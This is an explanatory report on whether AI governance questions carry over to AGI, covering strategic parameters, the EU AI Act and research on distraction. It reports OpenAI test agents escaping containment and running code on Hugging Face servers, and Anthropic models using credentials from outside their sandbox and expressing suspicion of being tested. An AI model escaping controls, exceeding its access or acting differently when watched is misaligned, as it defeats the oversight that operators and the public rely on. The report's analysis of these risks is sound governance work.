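# Do the governance questions of present AI carry over to AGI, and which strategic conditions change?

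## What the question asks and the terms it needs

AI governance is the set of decisions, rules and institutions that determine who may build, use, inspect or restrain artificial intelligence. Most of it concerns existing systems, but some people who work on it are also thinking about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as a capable human. They disagree about whether work on governing present systems prepares anyone to govern AGI. Some argue that AGI would raise the same questions as present systems, on a larger scale. Others reply that AGI would change the conditions under which today's answers work, above all the balance of power between states, the ease of attack compared with defence, and the behaviour of rivals in the years before AGI arrives.

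An incident from July 2026 provides a concrete case for the dispute. OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents (models that carry out a task over many steps with software tools) could attack computer systems, and the agents got round the controls meant to keep them off the internet. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, summarising OpenAI's investigation, reports that they communicated through unauthorised channels and used exposed credentials and other weaknesses to run code on dozens of servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, and later described the agents' actions as an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the test.

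The governance question here is who may set such an agent to work, and what the operator must have in place to keep it within its authorisation. People in computer security already have answers. In TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, a manager at the security firm Forescout attributes the failure to a gap between the limits the instructions described and the limits the technology enforced. He recommends better infrastructure, as one would expect from a security vendor, but this fits the facts of the case. On liability, Evgeny Zaretskov, security chief at the company SOFTSWISS, argues in ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* that the firm that selected the agent, connected it and decided its authority stays accountable for what it does. These answers leave room for some failure. The July agents exposed a limited amount of private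 data, and the companies found out within days and continued operating.

If an AGI took the agents' place, the question could stay the same word for word, but six days between break-in and detection would be a much more serious delay if the AGI could do most of what a skilled security team does and ran in thousands of copies. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, a rival laboratory, wrote in September that a more capable swarm with similar behaviour could, within 6 to 12 months, take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a lasting network of hijacked machines. No experiment supports this forecast. If he is right, detecting a break-in and repairing the damage will no longer be an acceptable answer, but if he is wrong, present practice may remain adequate for systems well beyond today's agents.

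### Four terms, one of them in dispute

A near-term application is a use of AI systems that exist now or need no large advance in capability. The July agents qualify, and so does a program that screens job applicants. AGI is defined by what a system can do, and transformative AI by its effects. Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, a research agenda from the University of Oxford, uses "transformative AI" for advanced AI that could radically change welfare, wealth or power. The term doesn't require generality, so a system that could only break into computers could count. Dafoe deliberately sets the threshold somewhere between the ordinary reorganisation of an industry and a change on the scale of the industrial revolution. He wants researchers to stay alert to small beginnings, and remarks that the first domesticated plants would not have looked revolutionary to most people. Superintelligence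 is AI far better than humans at all important tasks.

Some writers define AGI by how a system reasons and others by how well it performs. Dafoe defines it as AI that can reason broadly across domains. He accepts the odd consequences that an AGI could reason worse than an adult human, and that a collection of narrow systems could beat people at many tasks with no AGI among them. He expects the two definitions to cover the same systems in practice. A general reasoner could use the superhuman abilities that computers already have, such as memory and speed, and many problems probably have too little data and too many links to other fields for narrow systems to solve. This report uses the performance definition, which leaves open who decides which tasks count towards "most cognitive tasks" and whether "a capable human" means a competent office worker or a leading specialist.

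Dafoe also asks when the concept of AGI is useful for strategy. He argues that it matters more if general reasoning brings a bundle of other abilities with it, if that bundle has transformative effects, and if it arrives early compared with other transformative capabilities. He finds the second condition plausible and raises doubts about the other two. There might be several kinds of general reasoning, with AI superhuman at some and still poor at others. AGI might also be much harder to build than AI that is superhuman at hacking or surveillance, in which case large changes would come first from systems that are not general.

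The systems of late 2026 have made the line between present AI and AGI harder to draw. In 2018 Dafoe could describe existing AI as narrow, because a trained system solved one kind of problem and failed at simple neighbouring ones. That description no longer fits. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's November models solved two open problems in black hole physics, designed three working electronic devices and, in 30 hours, formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (put it into a form that a computer can check). In another company demonstration, described in Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 agents for eight days and produced a working prototype of an operating system. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser,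 according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, and OpenAI sells it only to approved security customers. Much of this evidence comes from the developers themselves, and the same generation of models has strange gaps. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 tasks from eleven fields but calls it bad at software engineering. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led a test of factual recall with a score of 54 on a scale from −100 to +100, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). OpenAI could therefore launch GPT-6 Astra in September with the phrase "now in the AGI era", which Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities* carried in its headline, while a sceptic who wants human reliability on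 every kind of task could look at the same record and disagree.

A law that takes effect "when AGI arrives" therefore has no agreed trigger, and forecasts of its arrival date are vague for the same reason.

### Question, answer and parameter

Much of the disagreement about whether present governance questions carry over to AGI is easier to follow if we distinguish questions, answers and strategic parameters. A governance question is a decision about who may build, use, inspect or restrain AI, and under what rules. An answer is a particular policy. A strategic parameter is a condition of the world that the best answer depends on, such as the ease of attack.

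A small calculation shows how a question can keep its wording while its best answer flips. Suppose an operator can either let its agents run and check on them afterwards, or pay for strict containment beforehand. Let $p$ be the yearly chance that a loosely watched agent breaks out, $q$ the smaller chance under containment, $L$ the damage an escaped agent does before somebody stops it, and $K$ the extra yearly cost of containment. Containment is then the better policy when

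$$(p - q)\,L > K$$

Suppose $p$ is 2%, $q$ is 0.5% and $K$ is 3 million dollars. The two policies then break even when $L$ is 200 million dollars. If an escaped agent does 10 million dollars of damage, containment prevents an expected loss of only 150,000 dollars a year and isn't worth its price. If the damage is a billion dollars, containment prevents an expected loss of 15 million a year, and the operator should pay for it. The operator faces the same question in both cases, but $L$ has changed, and it depends on conditions outside the operator's control, such as how easily one program can break into another and how fast defenders fix the vulnerability.

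Some quantities in the formula can get better as systems improve. Anthropic ran its recent models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed test environment), and a model could solve most of them only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). That is a steep fall in something close to $p$ while the models became more capable. But good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model suspects it is being tested, and the outputs of Mythos 5.2 and its public counterpart, Fable 5.2, expressed that suspicion more often than those of any other recent Claude model. Anthropic concedes that this makes their behaviour in real use harder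 to predict.

The formula also assumes that somebody can eventually compensate for the damage, which may not be true of loss of control. Hindustan Times reports that a United Nations scientific panel described loss of control in September as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. A policymaker who thinks this could be permanent may want to exclude it outright, regardless of the expected-cost comparison.

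Someone can therefore be right that today's questions carry over to AGI and still choose the wrong policy, because they also carried over an answer fitted to today's parameters. The opposite error is to conclude that all present work is useless because a parameter will change, even when the change does not affect the best answer. In the invented example, damage could rise from 10 million dollars to 150 million and the operator should still check afterwards.

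### The parameters in Dafoe's agenda

Dafoe is a useful source here because he holds both halves of the thought. He calls many near-term security challenges "lite" versions of later ones, and he also expects AI to alter the conditions that security policy takes for granted. He lists six such parameters:

- The security of nuclear retaliation is a state's confidence that enough of its weapons would survive a first strike to hit back, which better sensors or missile defences on the other side could undermine.
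- The offence-defence balance is how much a defender must spend to offset what an attacker spends.
- The stability of crises is the tendency of a confrontation to stop short of war, and it falls if machines escalate faster than people can manage.
- The efficiency of negotiation is how reliably the parties find and conclude a bargain that leaves all of them better off, perhaps with AI mediators to help.
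- The feasibility of privacy-preserving mutual surveillance is whether rivals can check that each keeps an agreement without exposing their secrets to one another, for example by means of cryptography.
- The volatility of the future balance of power is how far and how unpredictably economic and military strength may shift between states, which matters because a state that foresees its own decline has a motive to fight early.

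Dafoe offers these only as examples. Elsewhere in the agenda he asks whether AI will make it easier to destroy things of value than to capture them, and whether the first to develop a capability will gain a lasting advantage. Some of the six parameters could reduce danger, since better negotiation and mutual surveillance would make agreements easier to reach and keep. But changes in these parameters can also have opposing effects. A dense network of undersea sensors might help rivals verify a treaty on naval forces, but it might also reveal the submarines that one of them relies on for retaliation.

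None of the six parameters on the list requires AGI to change, which complicates any simple contrast between "now" and "after AGI". A narrow system that was very good at breaking into military networks could upset the offence-defence balance and the stability of crises while remaining, by the definitions above, a near-term application. A parameter can also affect policy before the technology expected to change it exists, because governments can act on their beliefs about that technology. Dafoe argues that even the perception of great military or economic potential could lead governments to take over the leadership of AI from companies and spend heavily on a race.

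### What "near-term" and "long-term" run together

If the conditions that matter can shift before AGI, sorting problems by date will mislead, and much writing on AI sorts them that way. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, looked at how researchers had defined "near-term" and "long-term" and found that the labels mixed four separate dimensions, all of them matters of degree. The first is capabilities, or whether researchers study current systems or much more advanced ones. The second is impacts, or whether they study immediate effects on society or effects much further into the future. The third is certainty, which runs from well-understood problems to speculative ones, and the fourth is extremity, which runs from effects of any size to those that are especially large.

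A single text can define "near-term" and "long-term" on different dimensions. In a 2017 career guide, the policy researcher Miles Brundage defined near-term issues by date, as those that society is grappling with today, but long-term issues mainly by capability, as those that arise only, or to a much greater extent, when AI is much more advanced. Prunkl and Whittlestone trace at least one public dispute to this kind of shift between dimensions. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI by citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on it coming soon. On Prunkl and Whittlestone's reading, Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important and how tractable it is to work on the risk today.

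Two examples show how far the dimensions can diverge. The first develops Prunkl and Whittlestone's worry that unfair decisions by current algorithms could entrench inequality for a very long time. The second is a deliberately mundane hypothetical.

| Dimension | A biased algorithm of the present kind decides on loans for decades | An AGI takes over the bookkeeping of one small firm |
|---|---|---|
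| Capabilities | Current | Far more advanced |
| Impacts | Long-lasting, since families denied credit pass less on to their children | Immediate, since the clerks lose their jobs within months |
| Certainty | Mixed: auditors can measure the bias now, but its effect on the next generation is a guess | Fairly high once AGI exists, very low as to when that will be |
| Extremity | Possibly large, across a whole population | Small |

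Only the capabilities row clearly supports calling the loan algorithm "near-term" and the AGI bookkeeper "long-term", as most people would. Prunkl and Whittlestone think these labels lead researchers to neglect the lasting effects of current systems, which neither the near-term nor the long-term camp clearly covers.

To say that governance questions carry over to AGI is to say that they still apply as systems move further along the capabilities dimension. This leaves open how far the other three dimensions would change at the same time. The damage that OpenAI's agents did in July was immediate, well documented and limited. An AGI that broke out in the same way would by definition be more capable, but whether the damage would also be extreme depends on the offence-defence balance, how fast the operator could detect and stop the system, and how rival states responded.

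## The argument that governance questions carry over to AGI

The case for continuity between present AI and AGI lies scattered over several papers, and no single author sets out all of it. Its parts come mainly from Dafoe's research agenda, from Baum's *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (2018) and from Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh's *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), a two-page comment in a scientific journal. Put together, they make an argument with four premises:

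1. Governing present AI and governing AGI are problems with the same structure.
2. Answers that work on present systems will also work on AGI, with adjustments.
3. Early rules and institutions shape later ones, so it is better to build them while the stakes are low.
4. Attention to present systems does not crowd out attention to AGI, or the other way round.

If all four hold, people who govern present systems well are also preparing for AGI, and nobody has to choose between the two tasks.

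The first premise supports only the claim that the questions will recur. If the second is also true, someone who has answered them for present systems has a head start on AGI. The third makes early work more valuable if the answers transfer, but dangerous if they don't, because wrong answers would persist too. If the fourth is false, work on hiring algorithms may take time away from work on AGI, and the benefits that follow from the other premises would have to outweigh that loss.

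### Small versions of large problems

The "lite" versions Dafoe describes are challenges such as autonomous weapons, malware and cyber operations that use AI, and political influence campaigns. He thinks solutions to these may serve as a foundation for solutions to their transformative successors. One of his examples is self-regulation, where researchers can already study how companies in other industries agreed on rules across borders and why some of those schemes failed.

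A governance problem can keep the same structure even when its scale changes enormously. A firm that sells a program for screening job applicants knows more about its faults than any regulator does. Rejected applicants bear most of the harm, and rivals who skip expensive tests can charge less. All of this could still be true if the firm sold an AGI, though the harm might fall on far more people. Dafoe also describes the catastrophic risks of AI as negative externalities, or harms to people other than those who cause them. He adds that these could be extreme, hard to predict, and spread across borders and generations.

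In a later chapter for *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, Dafoe compares the problem of making an advanced AI do what people intend with the way societies have always had to keep corporations, armies and political parties under control. The comparison gives governance researchers centuries of experience to draw on, but Dafoe considers the political problem unsolved and describes the existing solutions as patchwork that sometimes fails, as in military coups. He also expects the two problems to become entangled as AI strengthens some of the organisations that societies already struggle to control.

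Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh argue that it is a mistake to see immediate issues, such as privacy and algorithmic bias, as disconnected from the risks of broadly superhuman AI. They say long-term researchers should care about the present because today's research directions, policies and collaborations could significantly affect long-term outcomes. Researchers of present problems could also use long-term researchers' forecasts and contingency plans. These claims are about cause and useful exchange, so they could be true even if the two sets of problems were not at all similar. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh are often cited for the first premise, but their argument supports the third better.

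Baum gives a better example of technical problems that near-term and long-term AI share. In 2016 Dario Amodei and several colleagues published a list of problems in preventing unintended harm from AI. They described the problems in terms of near-term systems, but Amodei said in an interview that the problems mattered equally for long-term AI and that the distinction was unnecessary. Baum reports that both the near-term and long-term camps praised the list.

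However, some AGI problems may have no smaller version that people could survive, or none that includes the important part. Observing a system too weak to take control of its surroundings cannot reveal what it would do if it were strong enough. Similarly, a government's behavior with a modest lead in AI cannot reveal how it would behave with a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. In these cases, the present problem resembles the later one in most respects but lacks the feature that makes the later one dangerous.

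Baum's paper also quotes a hypothesis that could support a technical form of this objection. In 2014, the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed, as the core hypothesis of his field, that creating a broad intelligence is qualitatively different from creating a narrow one. If so, experience with narrow systems would teach us little about broad ones. The hypothesis looks weaker now than when Baum quoted it, because the broad systems of 2026 grew out of the same line of research as the narrow ones of 2014, and the people who govern them are already dealing with generality. But it could still be right about some further step toward AGI.

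A defender can reply that governments rarely practise on a whole problem. A general nuclear war has no survivable small version either, yet states learned to inspect civil reactors, count missiles and keep a telephone line open between leaders, and each skill reduced the danger somewhat. Dafoe's cautious wording allows for this, since he says that "many" near-term challenges are lite versions and recommends engaging with them to the extent that the problems or solutions are similar. The premise then holds for the components of AGI governance but offers little guidance on a failure that arises only when an AI system becomes strong enough to win.

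### Answers that need a second chance

In his Handbook chapter, Dafoe calls for "scalable governance", meaning solutions to pressing problems that will also be relevant to extreme problems later. His model is AGI safety, where scholars began with thought experiments about superintelligence and have increasingly also run experiments on existing systems, hoping the methods will scale.

Rules for a fast-moving technology tend to fall behind it, so Baum takes up a proposal by the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses to phrase them generally. His example is a rule to choose the AI design that is more beneficial to society. This rule would still make sense for AGI, but it would give a judge very little guidance. A rule this general stays relevant because it leaves the hard decision to whoever applies it later, so the question carries over to AGI largely unanswered.

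The main objection is that many good answers to present problems rely on mistakes that people survive. Carmakers recall faulty cars after some of them crash, and courts order compensation after somebody suffers harm. In *AI Governance*, Dafoe sorts opinions about the difficulty of building safe advanced AI in a way that makes this reliance explicit:

- On the easy view, developers can reliably prevent catastrophe for perhaps 1 to 10% of the cost of developing the system.
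- On the medium view, safety costs perhaps 10 to 100% as much as the system, and the outcome depends heavily on incentives.
- On the hard view, it costs more than the system itself, and building a safe superintelligence is like landing on the moon without ever having made a test launch.

People who hold the medium view can still be optimistic. Dafoe describes one such position, that companies have the wrong incentives today but will have better ones after a few accidents, once customers, courts and regulators react. He notes in a footnote that this assumes enough recoverable accidents will happen before an unrecoverable one.

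A simple model shows how much depends on this assumption. Suppose a society reforms its rules only after $n$ serious accidents, and each accident independently has a chance $u$ of being unrecoverable. The chance that the society gets to learn its lesson is

$$(1-u)^n$$

If it needs three accidents and $u$ is 1%, which might be plausible for an ordinary industry, the chance is 97%. The chance falls to 51% if $u$ is 20%, and to about 13% if $u$ is 50%. Nobody knows $u$ for AGI, but a policy of learning from accidents can be excellent when $u$ is 1% and reckless when it is 50%, even if regulators apply it equally well.

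Compensation has a similar limit. A company can't pay out more than it owns, so once the possible damage exceeds the company's value, the threat of a lawsuit gives it no reason to be more careful. An insurer or a government fund can raise the limit, but neither helps if the harm is permanent or nobody is left to compensate.

ASU Future of Being Human's *Responsible innovation and AI acceleration* (2025) adds an objection based on speed. Responsible innovation is a family of methods in which developers consult the people affected, reflect on their aims and change course in response. These methods need time, openness and joint deliberation. The article considers how they would fare in *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, laboratories keep breakthroughs secret and governments race one another. If capabilities jumped every month, ethics boards and public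 consultations could not keep up. The objection's strength depends on how plausible the scenario is, but it doesn't require an unrecoverable accident, because a response can fail simply by taking a year when events take a month.

The best reply is that many of today's governance measures take effect before any harm occurs. An operator can contain a system in advance, a developer can test it before release, and a government can require a licence. These measures don't rely on courts acting afterwards, but they do require someone to know that the test measures the right thing. Engineers have usually learned this by comparing test results with later failures, though near misses can supply some of the same knowledge. The July break-in by OpenAI's agents was a recoverable accident of the kind that Dafoe's optimists count on, and it gave other operators something to learn from while doing only modest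 harm.

The second premise therefore seems true of answers that people can check while mistakes still do little harm, and doubtful for answers that work by correcting mistakes. The same policy may contain both kinds of answer. For example, a rule on testing can carry over to AGI while the penalties that enforce it become ineffective.

### Rules that outlast their occasion

Even if today's answers fit AGI imperfectly, setting them early might still help. Dafoe wants to establish now, "while the stakes are relatively low", the principles and mechanisms that will be crucial in the long term. He adds that powerful actors will cooperate more readily now if they can see a long-term plan compatible with their interests. One could add that before anyone knows which company or country will lead, each has some reason to accept limits on the leader, and whoever pulls ahead loses that reason.

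Baum relies more on professional habits. He hopes to make it normal for AI researchers to consider the social effects of their work, starting with discrimination, military uses and the safety of medical AI or self-driving cars, because people are more easily interested in these than in speculative systems. Today's long-term AI will one day be near-term, and researchers who still hold the norm would then apply it to AGI. He thinks some might apply it to AGI sooner if reflecting on whose interests count leads them to care about future generations.

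Baum cites the norms against slavery, racism and sexism as evidence that norms can last. The example of AI research is less encouraging. In 2018 Dafoe described a strong ethos of openness among AI researchers, who wanted to publish their achievements, but he warned that this might change if AI came to seem dangerous or strategically important. Leading companies now routinely keep the details of how they train their best models secret. Some of this secrecy had safety reasons as well as commercial ones, but it shows that a nearly universal professional norm can give way within a few years when the value of breaking it rises. AGI would presumably raise that value further.

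The opposite worry is that early rules will last too long. A law that fits one year's AI systems can direct money, staff and legal practice towards the wrong things for the next twenty years. The European Union's AI Act is the largest test of this so far.

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed a law that sorted AI systems largely by their intended purpose. It would have banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and put heavy duties on high-risk ones, such as hiring and credit scoring. Most other uses faced light duties or none. The proposal had no separate regime for models that can do many different things. Such models are hard to classify this way because their developers have no single purpose to declare.

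Lawmakers were still negotiating the EU's AI Act when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has a separate chapter on general-purpose models and defines them partly by their ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Since August 2025, developers of new models have had to document them and adopt a policy on copyright. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. The risks listed in the Act's preamble include models that copy themselves and problems of keeping a model in line with human intent.

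So a law first written for narrow uses of AI acquired rules that could apply to an AGI on the European market, without anyone having to decide whether it was one. This is good evidence for the third premise. The 2021 proposal had brought together the officials, lobbyists and legislators who could respond when the technology changed. It is also evidence of a misfit, since legislators kept the original scheme and had to add a new chapter alongside it. Regulators now judge a hiring tool by its use and the model inside it by its general abilities.

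Lawmakers made this correction while they were still negotiating the Act. Later changes have required new legislation. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July. The law moved the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU law already regulated. The Commission had defended the delay by saying that the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were not ready.

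Europe changed its timetable within a few years, and the change made the law less strict. If ill-fitting rules locked in firmly, one would expect the original timetable to have stayed in place. On this evidence, early rules are at least as likely to weaken before they take full effect as to become hard to change. However, a single law can't settle the question, and a postponement is probably easier to pass than a redesign.

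The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate a model, require its developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. These powers are too new to judge by results. But the chapter lets the Commission adjust the training threshold as technology changes, without a new law, and other early rules could copy this feature.

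The Act's focus on the market may be a deeper problem. Its duties apply chiefly to developers who sell or otherwise supply their models in the EU. They extend to the development of such models, but would not clearly cover a company that used an AGI only for its own research, perhaps outside Europe. This wouldn't matter much for a hiring program, which is worth little to its maker until somebody buys it, but an AGI could be worth most to a developer that kept it for its own use.

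### Does one horizon distract from the other?

The fourth premise has caused the most bitterness. In a 2016 *New York Times* essay, which Baum quotes, the researcher Kate Crawford called warnings about superhuman machines a distraction from the discrimination that algorithms were already producing. The dispute resumed in May 2023, when leading AI scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A *Nature* editorial soon told people to stop talking about tomorrow's doomsday while AI posed risks today. The *Washington Post* ran a similar piece about elite universities and the AI apocalypse.

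*Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the *Nature* editorial, relies on a principle of risk management: the worse a possible disaster, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. This is a good reason to discuss AGI, but it doesn't answer the charge of distraction, because discussing a risk that deserves attention can still take attention from something else that deserves it.

Later critics have stated the charge more carefully. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) takes long-term risks seriously. It objects only that superintelligence and AGI receive an outsized share of the debate when highly capable existing models already need urgent governance. This objection could mean that the public stops worrying about present harms, that legislators stop dealing with them, or that funders and talented people go elsewhere. Any one of these could happen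 without the others, and researchers have good experimental evidence only on the first.

That evidence comes from three online experiments that Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran in 2024 with 10,800 participants, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as an existential threat. A second group read about immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The texts were real news items that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years,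 and how large their impact would be.

If headlines about existential risk distract people from immediate harms, people who read them should rate those harms lower. The table shows how much the average rating shifted among readers of these headlines. An asterisk marks results that were still statistically significant at the 5% level after correction for the number of tests, and a dash marks results the article doesn't give.

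| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (scale 1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (scale 1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Impact of immediate harm (scale 1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (scale 1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |

The headlines clearly worked, because they made people think AI more capable of existential harm. In the first study they also made people rate AI as more capable of immediate harm, the opposite of a distraction effect. In the second study, the perceived impact of immediate harm did fall by 0.42 points, a possible sign of distraction that just missed the corrected significance threshold (p = 0.051). The fall did not reappear when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the measure on the larger third sample. The 95% confidence interval for that result, estimated from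 the published figures, is roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a large distraction effect in the third study is unlikely, though a small one remains possible. Participants in the second study also rated only one randomly chosen statement from each category (existential harm, immediate harm and benefits), whereas those in the third rated every statement.

Participants in the third study also thought immediate harms were more likely, and more within AI's capability, than existential ones, whatever they had read. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The experiments justify the narrower claim that a few alarming headlines about extinction do not make ordinary people in these countries care noticeably less about bias or job losses.

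Rating scales don't capture the trade-offs in a budget. A participant can give both risks nine out of ten, but a ministry with money for twenty inspectors can't assign all twenty to both. Hoes and Gilardi did ask people to rank risks in the first two studies, which forces a choice, but their published test of distraction uses the ratings. Their participants also weren't legislators, editors or foundation officers, who have little time and hear about AI risk for years from people with an interest in persuading them. *Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn't distracted from current harms from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, addresses the more relevant question of whether attention to extinction has drawn resources away. The "likely" in its title is appropriate, because a proper test would require knowing what funders and parliaments would have done if nobody had mentioned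 extinction.

The AI Act offers limited, mixed evidence on whether concern about AGI distracts legislators from the harms of present AI. In 2023, at the height of public alarm, negotiators added duties for the most powerful models and kept those for hiring and credit, so they were able to address both. Three years later, the EU postponed the duties on hiring and credit, while its powers over general-purpose models took effect on schedule. Distraction could explain the delay, but the lack of finished standards explains it at least as well, and many companies with no interest in AGI had lobbied for it.

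Near-term concerns can also crowd out attention to AGI. Baum notes that many speakers at a series of White House events on AI in 2016 stressed short-term concerns over AGI, and he expects policymakers to find near-term issues easier in general. He recommends using this interest by emphasising near-term AI in practice. This advice is sensible where both camps want the same thing, but it neglects any task that only AGI makes necessary, because nobody will support such a task out of interest in near-term AI.

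### Agreement without shared reasons

Baum thinks the factions misjudge who their opponents are. He calls those who want attention for existing AI "presentists" and those who want it for radically transformative AI "futurists". Each group contains some people who care about the effects of AI on society and others who mainly want to build interesting systems. He would like the first kind, from both groups, to unite as "societalists" against the view that researchers should develop AI for its intellectual merit alone. He rewrites Crawford's passage to show how easily her complaint can be redirected at that view.

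The proposal identified a real common interest, and technical work on reliable AI still attracts both camps. But the main opponents of regulation in 2026 say they are serving society, by curing diseases or keeping their country ahead of a rival, so the label "societalist" fits them as well. Agreeing that AI should benefit society therefore does little to settle disputes over how to regulate it.

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the gap*, seek agreement on particular policies more than on fundamentals. They borrow the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from legal scholarship, where Cass Sunstein used it to explain how people who disagree about justice can still agree on a judgment or a law. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, Stix and Maas think the two research communities disagree on fewer points than they suppose, and argue that cooperation despite disagreement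 was key to the success of earlier groups of experts who shaped policy.

A duty to report serious AI incidents illustrates the method. A civil-rights lawyer might support it because it would expose unfair decisions, and someone worried about AGI because it would reveal early signs of loss of control. Both can help it pass in parliament without agreeing on the reason. Their agreement is least stable when officials decide what counts as an incident and which reports to investigate first, because their different reasons then matter again. If officials require reports only of harm to identifiable people, an agent that quietly disabled its own monitoring might never be reported.

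The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh weakens the division in a different way. In *Two types of AI existential risk* (2025), she distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive risk is the familiar kind, in which an abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller disruptions that worsen one another and weaken political and economic institutions, until a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

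Others have described parts of this process. The Trust & Technology Initiative's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* suggests that biased algorithms, unemployment and the concentration of power in technology companies could together lock in far more extreme global inequality. Dafoe made a related point in Wiblin and Harris's *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (2018), a podcast episode from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He said that even if algorithms and chips stopped improving, the AI of that time, with more data and sensors, could cause mass unemployment, give a few firms control of whole industries, enable universal surveillance and reveal most of the submarines on which nuclear retaliation relies.

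If Kasirzadeh is right about accumulative risk, the first premise is stronger than its usual defenders need it to be. A present harm would be part of the catastrophe as well as a small-scale version of it, so reducing that harm would directly reduce the larger danger. But the hypothesis is hard to test, because societies have absorbed many simultaneous shocks without collapsing, and we can't easily predict which combination would be too much. It also does little to address the fear of a single decisive event, since a society with fair lending and honest news might cope better with a rogue AGI but might still fail to stop it.

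### Questions, answers and capacity

Writers who say that governing present AI prepares for AGI can mean that the questions carry over, that the answers do, or that institutional capacity does, meaning people and organisations that can find new answers. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

The early history of nuclear weapons shows that a governance question can carry over to AI even when its earlier answer fits poorly. In 1946 a group of advisers that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer helped write the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, an American plan for international control of atomic energy. Dafoe, in the same interview, says the report identified the intrinsically dangerous steps in producing nuclear energy, so that an authority could control the few sites where they took place. The underlying question of how to separate dangerous uses of a technology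 from beneficial ones applies to AI unchanged. The report's answer applies poorly because a powerful agent made for one task can often do a dangerous one as well, and because the economic rewards of AI are much larger. The most transferable element seems to be the presence of people who understood both the physics and the politics when governments suddenly needed a plan.

The claim that governance questions carry over to AGI is the best supported of the three, but also the least informative, because it leaves the choice of policy open. It needs only the first premise. It also withstands the objection about unsurvivable failures reasonably well, because a question can be worth asking even when its present-day version leaves something out.

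The claim that answers also carry over depends on the second premise, so it has to be judged case by case. It is strong for measures that take effect before harm occurs and weak for those that need a surviving victim, a solvent defendant or several months of deliberation. Even a preventive measure can become the wrong choice if a strategic parameter changes.

Dafoe's case for working on AI governance rests mainly on building capacity. He predicts that any detailed plan for the international control of AI written many years in advance will almost certainly fail, since too much depends on the politics and technology of the moment. But he thinks the people who try to write one learn things they will need later. He estimates that perhaps 80% of the value of governance research lies in the expertise, reputations and contacts that researchers acquire, rather than in its published answers. This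 figure is a guess, and Dafoe had reason to think well of the field because he was helping to build it, but it fits his argument about uncertainty. He told Wiblin that anyone who can't confidently rule out a large risk should give it some share of a portfolio. Trained experts can adapt to a new scenario more easily than a finished treaty can be revised for one.

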